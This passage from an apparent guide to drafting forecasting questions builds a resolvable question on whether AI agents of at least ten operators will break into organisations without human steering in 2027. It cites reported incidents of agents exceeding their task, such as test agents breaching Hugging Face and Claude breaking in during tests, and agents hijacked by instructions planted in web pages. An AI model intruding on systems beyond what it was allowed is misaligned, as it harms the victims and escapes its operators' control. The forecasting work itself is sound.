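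A threshold of ten works better. If the expected number stays at six, the chance of ten or more is about 8%, and if it doubles to twelve, the chance is about 76%. These figures assume that operators appear independently. The question has to count operators rather than victims, because the Cairn hacker alone broke into more than 100 companies' websites.

Ten careless AI developers and ten criminals would still produce the same Yes. Splitting the question into three separates them:

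1. Will the agents of at least ten operators break into organisations without steering?
2. Will the agents of at least five operators do so when nobody intended it?
3. Will at least one unsteered intrusion stop an organisation's main service for 24 hours?

The question about intent needs a rule for hijacked agents. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page, and a company's agent follows them and breaks into another firm's network, the criminal intended the break-in but the company didn't. NIST, NSA and CISA call an action "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an "adversarial source" directed it.

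The question about harm needs a longer ban on steering, lasting until the damage is done. Otherwise an incident would still count if an agent got in and a person then shut down the service by hand. The 24 hours replace the looser phrase "at any given point" in Manifold's *Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way*.

| Ten unsteered | Five unintended | One harmful | What a reader learns about the known cases |
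|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | At least six operators broke in only on purpose; no long stoppage |
| Yes | Yes | No | Unsteered intrusions have spread, and at least five operators had one that nobody intended |
| No | Yes | No | At most four operators broke in only on purpose |
| No | No | Yes | Few operators, but at least one serious attack |

The single question would resolve Yes in the first two rows and No in the last two. A regulator who saw only a Yes couldn't tell whether to worry more about criminals or about AI companies' tests.

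### Precedents and late reports

Metaculus recommends thinking of plausible edge cases and stating how each would resolve. Past incidents are a good source of edge cases because forecasters can look up the facts. "Out for now" means that better evidence could change the ruling.

| Precedent | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | In | The agents broke into a company outside the test |
| Claude's break-ins during tests | In | The victims had not agreed; Anthropic counts once |
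| The Cairn campaign | In | The agents entered at least one company without help |
| exploit_agent | In | Nobody in the loop up to entry |
| Espionage campaign | Out | People approved the exploitation |
| JADEPUFFER, Taiwan, Spain | Out for now | No qualifying statement about steering |
| The Swiss attacks | Out for now | The role of people is unclear |
| The Indian payments | Out | CERT-In describes the attacks only as AI-assisted |
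| Gym booking, false police tip | Out | No entry as the question defines it |
| The Toronto researchers' worm | Out | It spread only on a test network |

The Swiss and Indian cases show why a label shouldn't decide the answer. The Hacker News headline calls the Swiss attacks "AI-assisted", but the summary mentions AI agents and two successful attacks on critical infrastructure. That label alone would have met the AI condition in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question.

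The writer also has to decide when to treat the facts as final. On 27 August, 42 days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) covered OpenAI's fuller report on it. Anthropic revised its July account after 41 days. A 45-day waiting period would have been long enough for both.

The model question therefore accepts first reports for 90 days after the end of 2027 and corrections for another 45 days. A correction can change whether a reported intrusion counts, but it can't add a new intrusion.

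### The complete question

> **Title:** Will the AI agents of at least ten operators break into organisations without human steering in 2027?
>
> **Background:** An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to. In November, Google reported that Russian-speaking hackers had fully automated the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. People played a larger part in some other cases, such as a 2025 espionage campaign that used Anthropic's model Claude, in which they approved the key steps. Up to six operators would have counted under these rules in 2026. Two companion questions cover intrusions that nobody intended and intrusions that stopped an organisation's main service.
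>
> **Criteria:** An operator is the person or organisation that started an agent and gave it its task. The question resolves Yes if at least ten operators count. An operator counts once, however many victims there are, if all four conditions hold for at least one organisation.
> 1. **Entry.** Between 1 January and 31 December 2027 (UTC), the operator's AI agent ran its own commands or programs on the organisation's computers, or used an account or key there that belonged to somebody else, without the organisation's agreement.
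> 2. **Choice.** The agent chose at least some of the steps it used to get in. Using a password that a person supplied is not such a step.
> 3. **Steering.** From the agent's first action against that organisation until it got in, no person chose, approved or corrected what it did next.
> 4. **Evidence.** A source that has seen the agent's instructions, its software, or the operator's or provider's logs states, in these or equivalent words, that an AI agent got in and that nobody steered it.
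>
> **Fine print:** People may build the agent, set its goal, name the organisation, start the agent, pay for it, watch it and use what it obtains. Failed attempts and breaches of a website's terms do not count. Two unnamed operators count separately only if a source gives evidence that they are different. The list of precedents is part of these rules.
>
> **Sources:** The resolver may use statements by the provider or the victim, findings by a government agency or court, and published investigations by people who examined the evidence. An operator's own account, even if the operator is also the provider, counts only if the operator publishes logs or lets an outsider examine them. News reports count only for what they attribute to these sources. Claims in a lawsuit do not count until a court accepts them or the company admits them.
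>
> **Dates:** The question opens on 15 December 2026, and forecasting closes on 31 December 2027 at 23:59 UTC. A source listed above must report the intrusion by 30 March 2028. The resolver uses each account as it stands on 14 May 2028 and ignores later corrections. The question may resolve Yes earlier, once ten operators have each met the conditions for 45 days.
>
> **Fallback:** If the evidence leaves a condition in doubt, that condition counts as not met. If the title and the criteria conflict, the criteria apply. If two reasonable readings of the criteria put the total on different sides of ten, the resolver annuls the question.
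>
> **Resolver:** A named person with no stake in the outcome publishes a list of the operators that count, with reasons. A second person checks it against the original sources, and a third decides any disagreement. Anyone may object within 14 days, and the third person then reviews the answer.

For the companion question on intent, the writer changes the threshold to five and adds:

> 5. No person, including an outsider who planted instructions for the agent to read, instructed or intended it to enter that organisation's systems. A case can still qualify if someone instructed the agent to attack other systems, including in a test.

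For the one on harm, the threshold is one operator, and the addition is:

> 5. Harm. The agent's own actions stopped the organisation's main service to its customers or the public for at least 24 hours in a row, and nobody steered the agent before the service stopped. A shutdown the organisation ordered only as a precaution does not count.

On Metaculus the staff would replace the three resolvers, and the writer would have to justify the extra work.

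### Checklist

1. Write down who will use the forecast and what they are worried about.
2. Choose one event that matches that worry, and give each further worry its own question.
3. Describe what the agent must do on the victim's systems.
4. List the human decisions that rule a case out, and the period in which they matter.
5. Specify what a source must have seen and what it must state.
6. List the acceptable sources, with a rule for operators that report on themselves.
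7. Count last year's qualifying cases, and set a threshold that could plausibly go either way.
8. Set the dates for the event, the first report and the last correction, with a time zone.
9. Write the fallback for doubt, conflicting rules and missing evidence, and name the resolver.
10. Apply the draft to past incidents, rewrite every clause behind an unclear answer, and count the Nos that are due only to missing evidence.
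11. Look for the most trivial event that would still produce a Yes.
12. Give two readers the same ten cases, and compare their reasons as well as their answers.
13. Add the precedents, check the title against the criteria, and publish.
14. Leave the text alone once forecasting has started, unless a clarification can't affect a reported incident.
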